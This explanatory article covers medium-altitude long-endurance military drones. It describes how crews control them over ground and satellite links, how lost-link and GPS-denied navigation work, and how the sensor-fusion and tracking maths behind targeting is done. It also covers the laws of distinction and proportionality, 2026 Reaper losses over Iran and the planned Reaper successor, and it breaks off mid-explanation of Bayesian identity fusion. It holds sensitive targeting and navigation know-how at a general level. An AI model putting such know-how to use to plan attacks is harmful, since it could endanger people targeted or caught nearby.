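# Onboard Autonomy in Long-Endurance Military Drones and Human Control of Lethal Decisions

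## What medium-altitude long-endurance drones are and how crews control them

A medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drone is an uncrewed aircraft that typically flies at roughly 3,000 to 15,000 metres for about a day or longer. Armed forces use these aircraft mainly to watch places such as roads, towns and stretches of sea. Most types in service can also carry missiles or guided bombs, so the same aircraft can find a target and attack it minutes later. Crews on the ground fly the aircraft, operate its sensors and fire its weapons over a ground link, the radio or satellite connection that carries commands to the aircraft and sensor data back. Software does a growing share of this work, and governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much more it should do.

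### The aircraft

Definitions of medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones vary. Janes' *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, a set of market definitions from the defence publisher, defines them as drones that fly below 50,000 feet (about 15,200 metres) and have more than 12 hours' endurance. European Security & Defence, a trade magazine, gives typical ceilings of 7,000 to 15,000 metres and allows some leeway. Payloads vary too much to define the class, from 150 kg to more than two tonnes. NATO instead sorts drones by weight and puts everything above 600 kg in its Class III, which includes both the 700 kg Bayraktar TB2 and the planned Eurodrone, at about 13 tonnes.

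The MQ-9A Reaper, in American service since 2007, is the best-known of these aircraft. General Atomics builds it, along with the longer-winged MQ-9B and the smaller Gray Eagle, which the US Army flies. Baykar of Turkey makes the light TB2 and the twin-engined Akinci, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Heron, and the Chinese state company AVIC makes the Wing Loong II. Airbus leads work on the Eurodrone, a joint project of Germany, France, Italy and Spain that has not yet flown. Boursorama's *Airbus nous a dit 'dehors'* puts the first flight in 2029 and reports that the French government has removed the funding for its own six systems.

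Most published performance figures come from manufacturers' brochures, such as General Atomics' *MQ-9B SkyGuardian* (2026) and *Gray Eagle 25M*, and IAI's *HERON MK II* (2026), or from product pages, such as Baykar's *Bayraktar TB2* and *Bayraktar AKINCI*. The Reaper's payload figure comes from the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, and its ceiling and endurance figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* entry. Figures for the Wing Loong II are less reliable. Majumdar and Parakala (2022), in the Janes news item *Update*, put its endurance at 32 hours, while *Wing Loong II*, an earlier article from the aviation publication AIN, put it at 20.

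| Aircraft | Ceiling | Endurance | Maximum payload | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9A Reaper | 50,000 ft (15,200 m) | 27 h; 34 h in the extended-range version | 1,701 kg | U.S. Air Force; Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| MQ-9B SkyGuardian | 40,000 ft (12,200 m) | 40 h | 363 kg inside, 1,814 kg outside | General Atomics |
| Gray Eagle 25M | 25,000 ft (7,600 m) | 40 h or more | 181 kg inside, about 680 kg outside | General Atomics |
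| Bayraktar TB2 | 20,000 ft (6,100 m) | 18 h or more | 150 kg | Baykar |
| Bayraktar Akinci | 40,000 ft (12,200 m) | 24 h or more | 1,500 kg | Baykar |
| Heron Mk II | over 35,000 ft (10,700 m) | up to 45 h | 490 kg | IAI |
| Wing Loong II | 29,500 ft (9,000 m) | 32 h (earlier figure: 20 h) | 400 kg | Majumdar and Parakala; AIN |
| Eurodrone (in development) | 40,000 ft (12,200 m) | up to 40 h | 2,300 kg | European Security & Defence |

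An aircraft cannot reach all of its maximum figures on one flight. By the Air Force's figures, a Reaper weighs 2,223 kg empty, holds 1,814 kg of fuel, and may weigh no more than 4,760 kg at take-off. Full tanks therefore leave about 720 kg for payload, less than half of what the aircraft can lift with less fuel. Independent estimates can also be lower than manufacturers' figures. Péria-Peigné (2023), in *TB2 Bayraktar*, put the Turkish drone's payload at under 100 kg and said it had to stay within 150 km of its control station because it had no satellite link. Baykar, its manufacturer, now lists a beyond-line-of-sight link.

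Medium-altitude long-endurance drones are slow and work best in uncontested airspace. According to unverified reports in New Atlas' *Attrition-tolerant Wildfire combat drone brings mass firepower*, the United States may have lost as many as 45 Reapers in the Iran conflict.

### The people and the ground link

The aircraft is one part of a larger system. The Air Force prices the Reaper as a unit of four aircraft with their sensors, a ground control station and a satellite link. It also needs spare equipment and several crews to keep a mission going around the clock.

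Two people control a Reaper in flight. The pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission, while the sensor operator works the cameras and radar and guides the weapons. Baykar's control stations have a further console for studying the images for intelligence. American crews also depend on intelligence analysts, often at another base, who watch the same video and send their interpretation by text chat or voice. Modern video systems make remote viewing easy. Baykar's lets many users follow one live feed, stores the video in 30-minute files and lets viewers tag what they notice so that colleagues can search for it later.

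The Air Force uses one crew for take-off and landing and another for the mission, an arrangement it calls remote split operations. A small team at an airfield near the theatre launches and recovers the aircraft by direct radio, which needs a clear line between antenna and aircraft. A mission crew in the continental United States flies it by satellite in between. This keeps most of the personnel at home, and satellite control also extends the aircraft's reach. IAI gives the Heron a mission radius of under 250 km by direct radio and over 1,000 km beyond line of sight. However, nobody stays with the flight from beginning to end. The launch crew hands over to a mission crew, which briefs the next crew when its shift ends. The people considering an attack may have watched a scene for only an hour, after their colleagues watched it all night.

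### What the sensors deliver

Most of what a crew sees is video. The Reaper's main sensor turret holds colour and black-and-white daylight cameras, as well as infrared cameras. The infrared cameras turn differences in heat into a picture, so they work at night. Crews can view the streams separately or blend them into one. The turret also contains a laser that measures distance and marks a spot for laser-guided weapons to home on. Video shows movement and behaviour well, but it covers only the small area where the camera points, and cloud blocks the view. Infrared shows a person as a warm shape, without facial features or the colour of a uniform.

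Synthetic aperture radar can image the ground through cloud and smoke, and in darkness. A larger antenna gives a sharper image, but no aircraft can carry an antenna hundreds of metres long. The radar instead sends out pulses as the aircraft moves and combines the echoes from many positions along the flight path, as though one very long antenna had received them all. The result resembles a grainy photograph. A related mode, moving target indication, shows moving vehicles over a wide area as dots. The dots show each vehicle's position and speed, but not whether it is an ambulance.

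Some signals receivers detect radars, which often have recognisable pulse patterns, and others detect communications devices such as radios and telephones. They can locate a transmitter and sometimes identify it, but the person holding it may not be its usual owner. For work at sea, General Atomics offers a receiver for the Automatic Identification System, which ships use to broadcast their identity, position and course by transponder. Ships' crews can switch the transponder off or enter false details.

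Each sensor cannot detect some things, so crews check one against another, for instance by pointing the camera at something that appears on radar. In sensor fusion, software does this work by combining data from several sensors into one estimate of what is where.

### One attack from search to damage assessment

American doctrine divides an attack on a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a Reaper crew is looking for a lorry carrying a rocket launcher in a district where someone has been firing rockets. With today's division of labour, the attack would go roughly as follows.

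1. Find. The radar shows a vehicle leaving an orchard, and the sensor operator swings the camera onto it. People have decided where to search, and now decide that this vehicle deserves a closer look.
2. Fix. The crew establishes the vehicle's exact position and tries to make out what it is. The long object on the back could be a set of launch tubes or a load of drainpipes. The crew and the analysts decide which, perhaps with the help of a signals report or an earlier recording.
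3. Track. The aircraft follows the lorry, and software may keep the camera centred on it. The lorry goes under a bridge and a lorry comes out. Somebody has to judge whether it is the same one, and whether following it is worth giving up the search elsewhere.
4. Target. The crew reports to a commander with engagement authority, meaning the person empowered to approve a particular attack. The commander decides whether the lorry is a lawful target and whether to attack it at all. If so, there remain the weapon, the aim point and the moment to settle, and these depend largely on who else is nearby.
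5. Engage. The pilot brings the aircraft into position, the crew makes a last check for bystanders, and the pilot releases a Hellfire missile. The sensor operator holds the laser spot on the lorry while the missile flies. If a child runs into the picture, the operator can still drag the spot, and with luck the missile, towards empty ground. A bomb that steers by satellite coordinates alone leaves the crew no such choice after release.
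6. Assess. The crew keeps watching. People decide whether the weapon destroyed the launcher, whether it hurt anyone else, and whether to attack again, which starts the sequence over from a scene full of smoke and rescuers.

The decision to fire gets most of the public attention, but it depends on earlier judgements. A commander who approves an attack on "the launcher" relies on someone else's judgement, made two steps earlier, that the target is a launcher. If software makes that judgement instead, the commander can have full formal authority over the attack but very little influence on who dies in it.

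### Three activities that software can take over separately

Flying a drone, interpreting its sensor data, and choosing whom or what to attack are separate tasks, and engineers can automate any of them while people keep the others. It is therefore more useful to describe a drone's autonomy task by task than as a single quantity that rises with each new model, as people often do.

Flying is the most automated part of operating these drones, but a drone that flies itself may still rely on people to identify what its cameras show. Baykar's TB2 taxis, takes off, cruises and lands automatically, yet its control station has seats for a pilot, a payload operator and someone to study the images. General Atomics' MQ-9 family can also fly routes fully autonomously, according to European Security & Defence, but standard procedure keeps a pilot and a sensor operator at the station at all times.

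Interpreting means turning raw signals into a statement such as "rocket launcher, heading north". Baykar says the Akinci has artificial intelligence that supports signal processing, sensor fusion and awareness of the surroundings in real time. Software of this kind can draw a box around every vehicle in a video and leave all decisions about what to do next to people.

A weapon can choose a target with little ability to interpret what it senses. IAI's Harpy, an expendable drone that dates from the last century, loiters until it detects a radar's emissions and then dives onto the source. It interprets little beyond a radio signal, but it fits the usual description of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

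In a control station, automated interpretation and human choice are less clearly separated. An operator who picks from a software-generated list of candidates never considers what the software left off. Automated interpretation can therefore narrow the operator's choice even if nobody decided to automate that choice.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs the choice of targets whether a person or a machine makes it. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty to which the United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties. But the International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2005 study of customary law, counts the three rules below as binding on every state.

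The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A lorry carrying rockets meets that test, but the same model taking flour to market does not, though the two may look alike from 6,000 metres. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds put them out of action. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that he or she is.

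Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids attacking it if the attacker may expect to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city may justify a risk to bystanders that destroying an empty one would not. The test is what the commander could reasonably expect from the information available beforehand, so unexpected civilian harm does not by itself prove a breach, and a reckless attack can be unlawful even if no civilians are harmed.

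The duty to take precautions in attack applies throughout an operation. Planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm as far as feasible. They must warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. For the lorry, this could mean waiting twenty minutes until it has left the village. A drone that can stay overhead makes waiting possible, which is one of the better arguments for using such aircraft.

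### Why endurance matters

Long flights also produce much more data than a crew of two can examine. According to IAI, a Heron can run up to six sensors at once and fly for up to 45 hours, so one flight could produce at most 270 hours of sensor data. While the crew watches a courtyard on camera, they may miss vehicles on the road behind it, even if the radar has recorded every one. An air force can assign more analysts to review the data. It can also have computers on the aircraft do some of the analysis, which is called edge processing, so that the aircraft transmits "three vehicles at the orchard" instead of an hour of footage of trees.

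A 40-hour flight includes at least one full day and one full night, and needs five successive mission crews working eight-hour shifts. The scene below can change during that time. Cloud may move in, and around dawn and dusk, objects and the ground behind them can reach the same temperature, so the infrared image loses contrast. A street that was empty at take-off may fill with people on market day, a family may move into a building that held a weapons store, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire.

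This matters most for operating limits, which are the restrictions a human sets in advance on a system's area, time, target types and number of attacks. A commander who permits attacks on launchers in a certain district relies on what the district looked like at the time, and that information can be a day and a half old when a launcher appears. A crew connected to the drone by a ground link can see the street as it is now and hold fire. Without that link, the decision depends on the software or on limits set before take-off.

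## How these drones fly with less help from the ground

### Direct and satellite links

Direct radio needs a clear line between the ground antenna and the aircraft, so hills and the Earth's curvature limit its range. The radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres, which gives about 320 km at 6,000 metres and about 225 km at 3,000 metres. Terrain and weak signals shorten the range in practice, so IAI's figure of under 250 km for the Heron is consistent with these estimates.

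When the aircraft is beyond the horizon, it sends its signals to a satellite, which relays them to a ground station, and cables carry them to the crew. The Reaper's dish antenna sits inside the bulge on its nose and turns to stay pointed at the satellite. The Reaper uses the C band for direct radio control and the higher-frequency Ku band for satellite control.

Commands to change course or turn the camera take only a few kilobits per second, as do the aircraft's reports of its position, fuel and faults. One video stream takes a few megabits per second, roughly a thousand times as much. Satellite capacity is expensive and many users share it, so a crew may have to accept fewer or poorer video streams from a distant aircraft than from one nearby. A receiver can also pick a slow signal out of noise more easily than a fast one, so interference may cut off the video while short commands still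 get through. A "lost link" can therefore mean anything from a frozen picture to complete silence.

### Delay and automatic landing

Satellite control of these drones has mostly relied on geostationary satellites, which circle the Earth once a day above the equator and so appear to stand still in the sky. They orbit at a height of 35,786 km. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so the trip up and back down takes

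2 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.24 seconds.

A pilot who moves the controls sees the result at least 0.48 seconds later, because the command has to reach the drone and the picture has to come back. Compressing the video, encrypting it and routing it through ground networks add to the delay, which can exceed a second in total.

Delay hardly matters at cruising height, but it does near a runway. Suppose a drone approaches at 50 metres per second on the usual three-degree slope, sinking about 2.6 metres each second, and the full delay is 1.5 seconds. Even if the pilot reacts instantly to a gust, the aircraft travels 75 metres and sinks nearly 4 metres before the correction takes effect. Delay also leads pilots to overcorrect. The pilot sees a wing drop, moves the stick, sees no change and moves it further. Both corrections then take effect, the aircraft rolls too far the other way, and the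 pilot is now correcting an error that is already out of date.

A launch crew near the airfield avoids most of this delay by using direct radio. Automatic landing avoids it altogether, because the aircraft measures its own height, speed and position many times a second and corrects them on board. The distant crew only has to order the landing or call it off, and a second's delay does little harm to either order. Automatic take-off works the same way. With both, a mission crew overseas can use an airfield that has no drone pilots, although somebody there still has to refuel and arm the aircraft.

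Satellites in low orbit shorten the delay. A signal takes about 0.004 seconds to travel up to a satellite at 550 km and back down, although the processing delays remain. Each satellite crosses the sky in minutes, so the link has to pass from one to the next throughout the flight. Landing a drone by hand would be easier over this link than through a geostationary satellite, but there would be little reason to do it.

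### Flying the route and handling faults

Landing is one part of autonomous flight management, the onboard software that flies the route and handles faults and link loss without continuous piloting. The software has three layers. The lowest moves the control surfaces many times a second to keep the wings steady. The middle layer holds the chosen speed, height and heading. The top layer follows a list of waypoints and calculates the heading to the next one. A pilot can give orders at any layer, but on a long flight usually gives them at the top, such as an order to fly to a point and circle it at 6,000 metres until six o'clock.

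The same software monitors the aircraft for faults. If one of three airspeed sensors gives a different reading from the other two, the software can ignore that reading. If a generator fails, it can switch off the radar to save power for the flight controls. If the engine fails, it can work out which airfields are within gliding distance. An aircraft that glides 15 metres forward for every metre of height it loses can cover 90 km from 6,000 metres, or less in a headwind. Engineers write most of these responses in advance as rules, which makes them predictable, but the aircraft may respond badly to a combination of faults that nobody foresaw.

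### When the link fails

Every flight has a preset plan for losing the link. Plans vary by aircraft and mission, but typically the aircraft first waits briefly, since most interruptions pass. It then tries its backup radio and may climb, which extends the range of a direct link. If contact isn't restored, it flies to a chosen point and circles there for a set time. After that it returns along a preset route and either lands automatically or circles near the airfield until the launch crew takes control by direct radio.

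The crew has to update this plan during the mission. A route home that was safe at take-off may later run through a thunderstorm, a neighbouring country or the range of an air-defence battery. The plan can also fail. In September 2009 an American F-15E shot down a Reaper over northern Afghanistan because the drone's crew had lost control of it and it was heading for the border.

A Reaper can release a weapon only on its crew's command, so it cannot start a new attack while the link to the crew is down.

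### One crew, several aircraft

Once software does the flying, one pilot can supervise several aircraft. The control station shows them on one map, and the pilot gives each a route or a point to circle. Each aircraft generally has its own sensor operator while following something, because keeping a camera on a lorry in traffic and working out what its driver is doing takes a person's full attention. If one aircraft develops a fault or its crew prepares an attack, the pilot can leave the others circling or hand them to a colleague.

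The number of aircraft one pilot can supervise depends largely on how often two of them need attention at the same moment. Suppose each of four aircraft needs attention 15% of the time, at random. The chance that two or more need it at once is 1 − 0.85⁴ − 4 × 0.15 × 0.85³, or about 11%, which comes to more than two and a half hours a day. The real figure would probably be higher, since one storm or one jammer can affect all four at once. New Atlas reports that the low-orbit satellite networks planned for General Atomics' Wildfire drone could handle dozens of aircraft simultaneously, but the number a crew can supervise still depends on its workload.

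### Navigating without satellite positioning

Satellite positioning signals, such as GPS, are very faint when they reach an aircraft, so a modest transmitter can drown them out. An enemy can also broadcast false signals, which is called spoofing. This may be worse, because the receiver keeps showing a plausible position. Losing GPS is a different fault from losing the ground link, but the same enemy may cause both, and the aircraft then has to fly its lost-link plan without GPS.

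The usual fallback is inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure every change in the aircraft's speed and gyroscopes measure every turn, and a computer adds these up to work out how far the aircraft has moved from its last known position. The method needs no outside signal, so it cannot be jammed, but its errors accumulate. In the first minutes, a constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*bt*² after time *t*. If *b* is 0.001 m/s², a ten-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the position is wrong by 1.8 metres after one minute and by 180 metres after ten.

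Over several hours, the error grows more slowly than this formula suggests, and engineers usually quote a drift per hour instead. A good aircraft unit commonly drifts about one nautical mile (1.85 km) per hour, while small, cheap units are much worse. If an aircraft drifting at one nautical mile per hour loses GPS six hours from home, its position estimate could be off by about 11 km when it arrives. That is accurate enough to find the right district, but not a runway 45 metres wide.

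The aircraft corrects the drift by comparing the ground below with a stored map. In terrain matching, a radar measures the aircraft's height above the ground, and the computer subtracts this from its height above sea level to get the elevation of the land. Repeated readings along the route give a profile of hills and valleys, which the computer searches for in its map. Image matching does the same with a camera and stored pictures, using features such as road junctions and river bends. If a match fixes the position to within 50 metres every half-hour, the error grows to only about 1 km before the next fix. Terrain matching fails over the sea and flat plains, where all profiles look alike. Image matching has trouble with cloud, fresh snow and places that have changed since they were photographed, including towns destroyed by war.

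Companies already sell image-based navigation for smaller strike drones. Airforce Technology's *AEVEX wins $50m USAF contract to enhance uncrewed strike platform* (2026) describes a contract for a long-range aircraft meant to work where GPS is limited or absent. AEVEX did not name the aircraft, but the description fits its Disruptor. AEVEX says the Disruptor weighs up to 83.9 kg at take-off, can fly for more than 14 hours, and tracks features of its surroundings to find its position and strike accurately. An aircraft of that size carries far less than a Reaper.

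Navigation errors also affect control over attacks. If a commander limits attacks to one district, software can enforce the limit only by comparing the aircraft's estimated coordinates with the district's boundary. With an 11 km error, the software may treat a village outside the district as inside it. The target coordinates the aircraft calculates contain the same error, although a laser-guided missile would still home in on the spot the crew marks.

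### Reaper losses in the war with Iran

The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 has shown how vulnerable these aircraft are, but the evidence on why they were lost is patchy. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a full count. Its clearest on-record statement came in May, when Lieutenant General David Tabor of the Air Force told the Senate that about 135 Reapers remained. *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026), Washington Post reporting reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, recounts his testimony and puts the pre-war fleet at about 185, of which 165 belonged to the Air Force and 20 to the Marine Corps. A Marine spokesperson said the Corps had lost none. If Tabor meant only Air Force aircraft, about 30 had been lost by May.

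Other American figures come from officials who mostly spoke anonymously. ABC News' *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed* (2026) gives an early count, and MyInd's *US lost nearly 30 US Reaper Drones worth $1 billion* (2026) relays Bloomberg's figures from May. The Jerusalem Post cites a defence official's estimate from July. The New York Times received the latest count in early December, which the Azerbaijani news item *NYT* (Report.az, 2026) summarises. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claim a higher number, according to *US has suffered far greater military losses in war on Iran* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, but nobody has independently verified it.

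| Date in 2026 | Reapers lost | Origin of the figure | Causes given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | more than 12 | two US officials, in ABC News | Iranian missiles, or fire that hit them on the ground |
| May | at least 24, perhaps 30 | Bloomberg, relayed by MyInd | shoot-downs, strikes on the ground, irreparable damage, accidents |
| July | roughly 30 | a US defence official, in The Jerusalem Post | Iran downed them |
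| August | at least 45 | three US officials, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | shoot-downs, and crashes after link failure |
| December | 51 | US officials, relayed by Report.az | none |
| December | 58 (unverified claim) | Revolutionary Guards, in Press TV | Iranian air defences |

The figure of 45 has since appeared in the October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), but the update cites the August newspaper report and so does not independently confirm it. The same list has only three MQ-1s, the designation that covers the Gray Eagle, whereas the officials in December counted 18. An Israeli account of the New York Times report, ynet's *ניו יורק טיימס* ("New York Times"), says the Pentagon has published no data on drone losses since 25 October.

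No public source divides the total by cause. Subtracting July's 30 from August's 45 would not give the number lost in other ways, because the counts cover different periods. The report of link failures comes from a fourth official, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer, who said an unspecified number of Reapers crashed after communications failed. Jamming, faulty equipment or something else could have caused those failures. Some accidents would have happened without a war. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum* puts the usual American losses outside combat at three or four a year.

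That article also compares the 135 remaining Reapers with a required minimum of 189. If the pre-war count of 165 is right and covers the same aircraft, the Air Force was below its minimum before the war began. Altman reports in *USAF Scrambling To Buy What Few MQ-9 Reapers It Can Find* that the Air Force has since been buying unused Reapers from General Atomics.

Some of these losses are stronger arguments for autonomy than others. Better lost-link software might have saved some of the Reapers that crashed after communications failed. It would not have saved a Reaper that was on the ground when a missile hit its airfield, and it would have done little to protect a slow aircraft within range of an air-defence battery. The Air Force's main response to such attacks is to buy cheaper aircraft.

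### The Massed Modular Aircraft programme

The Massed Modular Aircraft is the planned successor to the Reaper. The Air Force started the programme in July 2026 with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. In its request to industry, the unit called relying on small numbers of aircraft costing over $30 million each "unsustainable" against increasingly cheap air defences, as quoted in Defense Daily's *DIU And Air Force Collaborating On MQ-9A Follow-On*.

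The Air Force wants at least 180 of the new drones at about $10 million each, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). That price excludes sensors, weapons and other mission equipment, while the $30 million to $50 million usually quoted for a Reaper includes them, so the saving will be smaller than it looks. To keep the price down, the Air Force will accept lower performance and less protection, and it may buy aircraft with shorter service lives. It requested a payload of at least 2,800 pounds (1,270 kg) and a range of 8,000 nautical miles (14,800 km). Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, who leads the service's modernisation, described a "4,000 miles-type class", which would roughly match the requested range if he meant the distance out before turning back.

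The Air Force originally planned to have a full-scale prototype within 21 months of awarding contracts and 20 operational aircraft by fiscal year 2031. After the losses over Iran, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink ordered officials to move faster. On 14 October he said the service would field operational prototypes by 2028 and start large-scale production in 2029, as The Vanguard USA reports, though he added that this depends heavily on funding from Congress.

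The Vanguard USA also attributes to Meink a goal of 100 Massed Modular Aircraft by 2029 and 500 by 2032, but this is doubtful. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), from an investor site, links the 500 to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a separate programme for uncrewed jets that fly with fighters. A hundred aircraft by 2029 would also be many for a design that only enters large-scale production that year. Niemi's figure of at least 180 is safer to use.

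By the end of September, seven companies were reportedly still competing: Anduril, Chaos Industries, General Atomics, Grid Aero, Otto Aerospace, Shield AI and Swarm Aero. Unnamed sources gave the names to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the Air Force declined to confirm them. Two weeks later, Meink said that the service was "just awarding the contract now", but did not say to whom. As of early December, the Air Force appears not to have named any winners.

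General Atomics' entry is the Wildfire, which New Atlas describes as a cheaper drone for use in larger numbers, probably with a turboprop engine. Its advertised ferry range matches the 8,000 nautical miles in the request, a distance that would take 40 hours to fly at 200 knots. The company says the drone could carry two long-range anti-ship cruise missiles or four Joint Strike Missiles, as well as sensors or cargo pods. Crews would control it through low-orbit satellites, and it would have more onboard autonomy than earlier aircraft.

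Meink did not say who would approve the Massed Modular Aircraft's attacks. He called it "essentially the autonomous strike platform, the autonomous bomber", which suggests that it would choose its own targets, but Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the planned aircraft semi-autonomous. The Air Force has been more explicit about the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and in July one of Anduril's prototypes fired a live missile at a simulated target. Primary Ignition reports that Anduril's software received the target data, a human operator authorised the shot, and the Air Force confirmed to reporters that only a human may release weapons. The Air Force plans to reuse that programme's software architecture for the Massed Modular Aircraft, but this would not oblige it to keep the same rule on weapons.

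### Does a lost link require lethal autonomy?

A drone that loses its link needs software to fly, navigate and land, and engineers can build that software without giving the drone authority to attack. If Reapers crashed over Iran because their links failed, permission to fire would not have kept any of them in the air. A common argument for autonomous attack is that an enemy will try to jam the link, which would make a drone that needs permission to fire useless. The argument is right that enemies will try this, but it treats flying without a link and attacking without permission as a single ability.

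If the crew following the lorry with the rocket launcher loses its link to the aircraft when the aircraft has ten hours of fuel left and is four hours from base, the aircraft can circle for five hours while the crew tries to restore contact, and still keep one hour of fuel in reserve. It can also go on filming the lorry and bring the recording home, or send a summary once the link returns. If the area is too dangerous to circle in, it can leave at once. Medium-altitude drones have these options because they are built to return to base, whereas an expendable drone that cannot land may have to attack or crash if it loses its link.

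If a drone holds fire, a launcher may fire on a town while the drone circles overhead. In a war where jamming lasts for weeks, a force that sends its drones home whenever the link fails may have to give up most of its drone attacks on moving targets. This is a serious argument for more autonomy, but it concerns military advantage, and its strength depends on the target. A commander can approve a bridge's coordinates before take-off, as commanders have long done with cruise missiles, because the bridge will still be there tomorrow. A lorry may be gone in ten minutes, or have a family in the back by then. An attack that a commander approved just before the link failed falls between these cases, and raises the question of how much targeting autonomy is compatible with meaningful human control.

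A link far too slow for video can still carry photographs. At 10 kilobits per second, a compressed photograph of 50 kilobytes takes 40 seconds to send. A commander could look at it and reply with a yes or no, which would take a fraction of a second to transmit. One photograph shows much less than live video, and a child may walk into the street during those 40 seconds. But it keeps a person in the decision when the link would otherwise count as lost, provided that the drone can pick out the right photograph to send.

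## How onboard computers process and combine sensor data

With edge processing, computers on the drone search hours of images for the right objects. Software detects objects in the sensor data, tracks them, combines measurements from several sensors, selects what to send and transmits it. A mistake at one stage carries over into the next, and the crew may see only the end result.

### From image to track

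A computer can work out the ground position of an object in an image only if it knows where the camera was and which way it was pointing. The aircraft therefore stores each frame with the time, its own position and the camera's direction, and software calculates where the line of sight to the object meets the ground. Suppose the lorry with the rocket launcher is 8 km from a drone flying at 6,000 metres. A sideways error of 0.1 degrees in the camera's direction shifts the lorry's calculated position by about 14 metres. The same error up or down shifts it by about 19 metres, because the camera looks at the ground at a slant.

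Onboard computers detect objects in video in two main ways. Motion detection lines up successive frames to cancel out the aircraft's own movement, then looks for what has changed. It can find a moving lorry only a few pixels long, but it misses parked ones. Object detection uses a neural network, a program that engineers train on many labelled images, to find shapes that resemble lorries, boats or people. It can also find parked vehicles, but it needs more detail. The network gives each object a class, such as "lorry", and a score, and people set the threshold score at which the computer reports the object. With a lower threshold, the computer finds more launchers but also mistakes more harmless objects, such as loads of drainpipes, for launchers.

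A tracker joins single-frame detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, movement and type. *The standard exchange of motion indicators by image-based trackers* (Randall and Antonisse, 2011) divides tracking into five stages. The tracker prepares the image, detects motion, joins detections that fit one path into short pieces called tracklets, uses appearance to join tracklets into longer tracks, and looks for connections between tracks.

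When the lorry goes under a bridge, its tracklet ends. When a lorry comes out, the software starts a new tracklet and compares size, colour and shape to estimate whether it is the same vehicle. If the software joins the wrong tracklets, it assigns everything recorded about the launcher to a different lorry, and the crew's map can still show one unbroken line. A careful designer would mark the join as a guess so that somebody could check the images from both sides of the bridge.

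### Combining measurements of position

Sensor fusion uses the strengths of both radars and cameras. When a vehicle stops, it disappears from the radar's moving-target display, but a camera can keep it in view. Cameras also measure direction better, while radars measure distance better.

The software first aligns the measurements in time and position. If the radar measures the lorry half a second before the camera does, and the lorry is moving at 20 metres per second, the two positions will differ by 10 metres even if both measurements are exact. The computer moves the older measurement forward using the lorry's estimated speed. It also converts the radar's distances and the camera's angles into the same map coordinates.

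The software then matches each new detection to an existing track. Suppose the track's predicted position has a typical error of 15 metres and the new detection has a typical error of 10 metres. The typical difference between them is √(15² + 10²), or about 18 metres, so the software might accept any detection within three times that distance, 54 metres. On an empty road, only one vehicle is likely to qualify. In a convoy, several will, and the software can either take the best match or keep several possibilities open until later measurements rule some out. Keeping them open is safer but takes more computing power, because the possible combinations multiply with every frame.

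Finally, the software updates the estimate. It takes an average that gives more weight to the more accurate measurement, in proportion to the inverse of each measurement's variance, which is the square of its typical error σ. For two measurements x₁ and x₂, the combined position and its error are

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

σ = 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

For example, the radar might place a lorry 340 metres past a bridge with an error of 20 metres, while the camera places it at 310 metres with an error of 10 metres. The camera gets four times the weight, so the combined position is 316 metres. The combined error is 1 ÷ √(1/400 + 1/100), or about 8.9 metres, slightly smaller than the camera's error alone. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking, repeats this calculation with every new detection, using the track's predicted position in place of one of the two measurements.

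The formula gives the same estimated error however far apart the measurements are, so the combined position is reliable only if the measurements have been correctly matched to the same object. If the radar had measured another lorry, 800 metres past the bridge, the combined position would be 408 metres, where there is no lorry, and the estimated error would still be 8.9 metres.

The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together, the true error of the same average is 10.6 metres. That is worse than using the camera alone, but the software would still report 8.9 metres. Navigation errors are an extreme case because both sensors calculate the lorry's position from the aircraft's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is off by 50 metres, both measurements shift by the same 50 metres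 and still agree.

When drones share data, their estimates can come to depend on the same measurements. One aircraft sends its track to another, which combines it with its own and sends the result back. If the first aircraft treats the reply as new evidence, it counts its own measurement twice. When an estimate with a 10-metre error is combined with a copy of itself, the formula for independent estimates gives an error of 7.1 metres, although the actual error is still 10 metres. Engineers can prevent this by recording where each measurement came from, or by using more cautious formulas when they do not know how much two estimates depend on each other.

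### Combining evidence about identity

Software can also use Bayes' rule to combine evidence about what an object is. For example, it can start with the prior odds, which are the odds that a vehicle is a launcher before any sensor has examined it. It then multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio for each sensor, which measures how much more often the software gives the label "launcher" to real launchers than to other vehicles.

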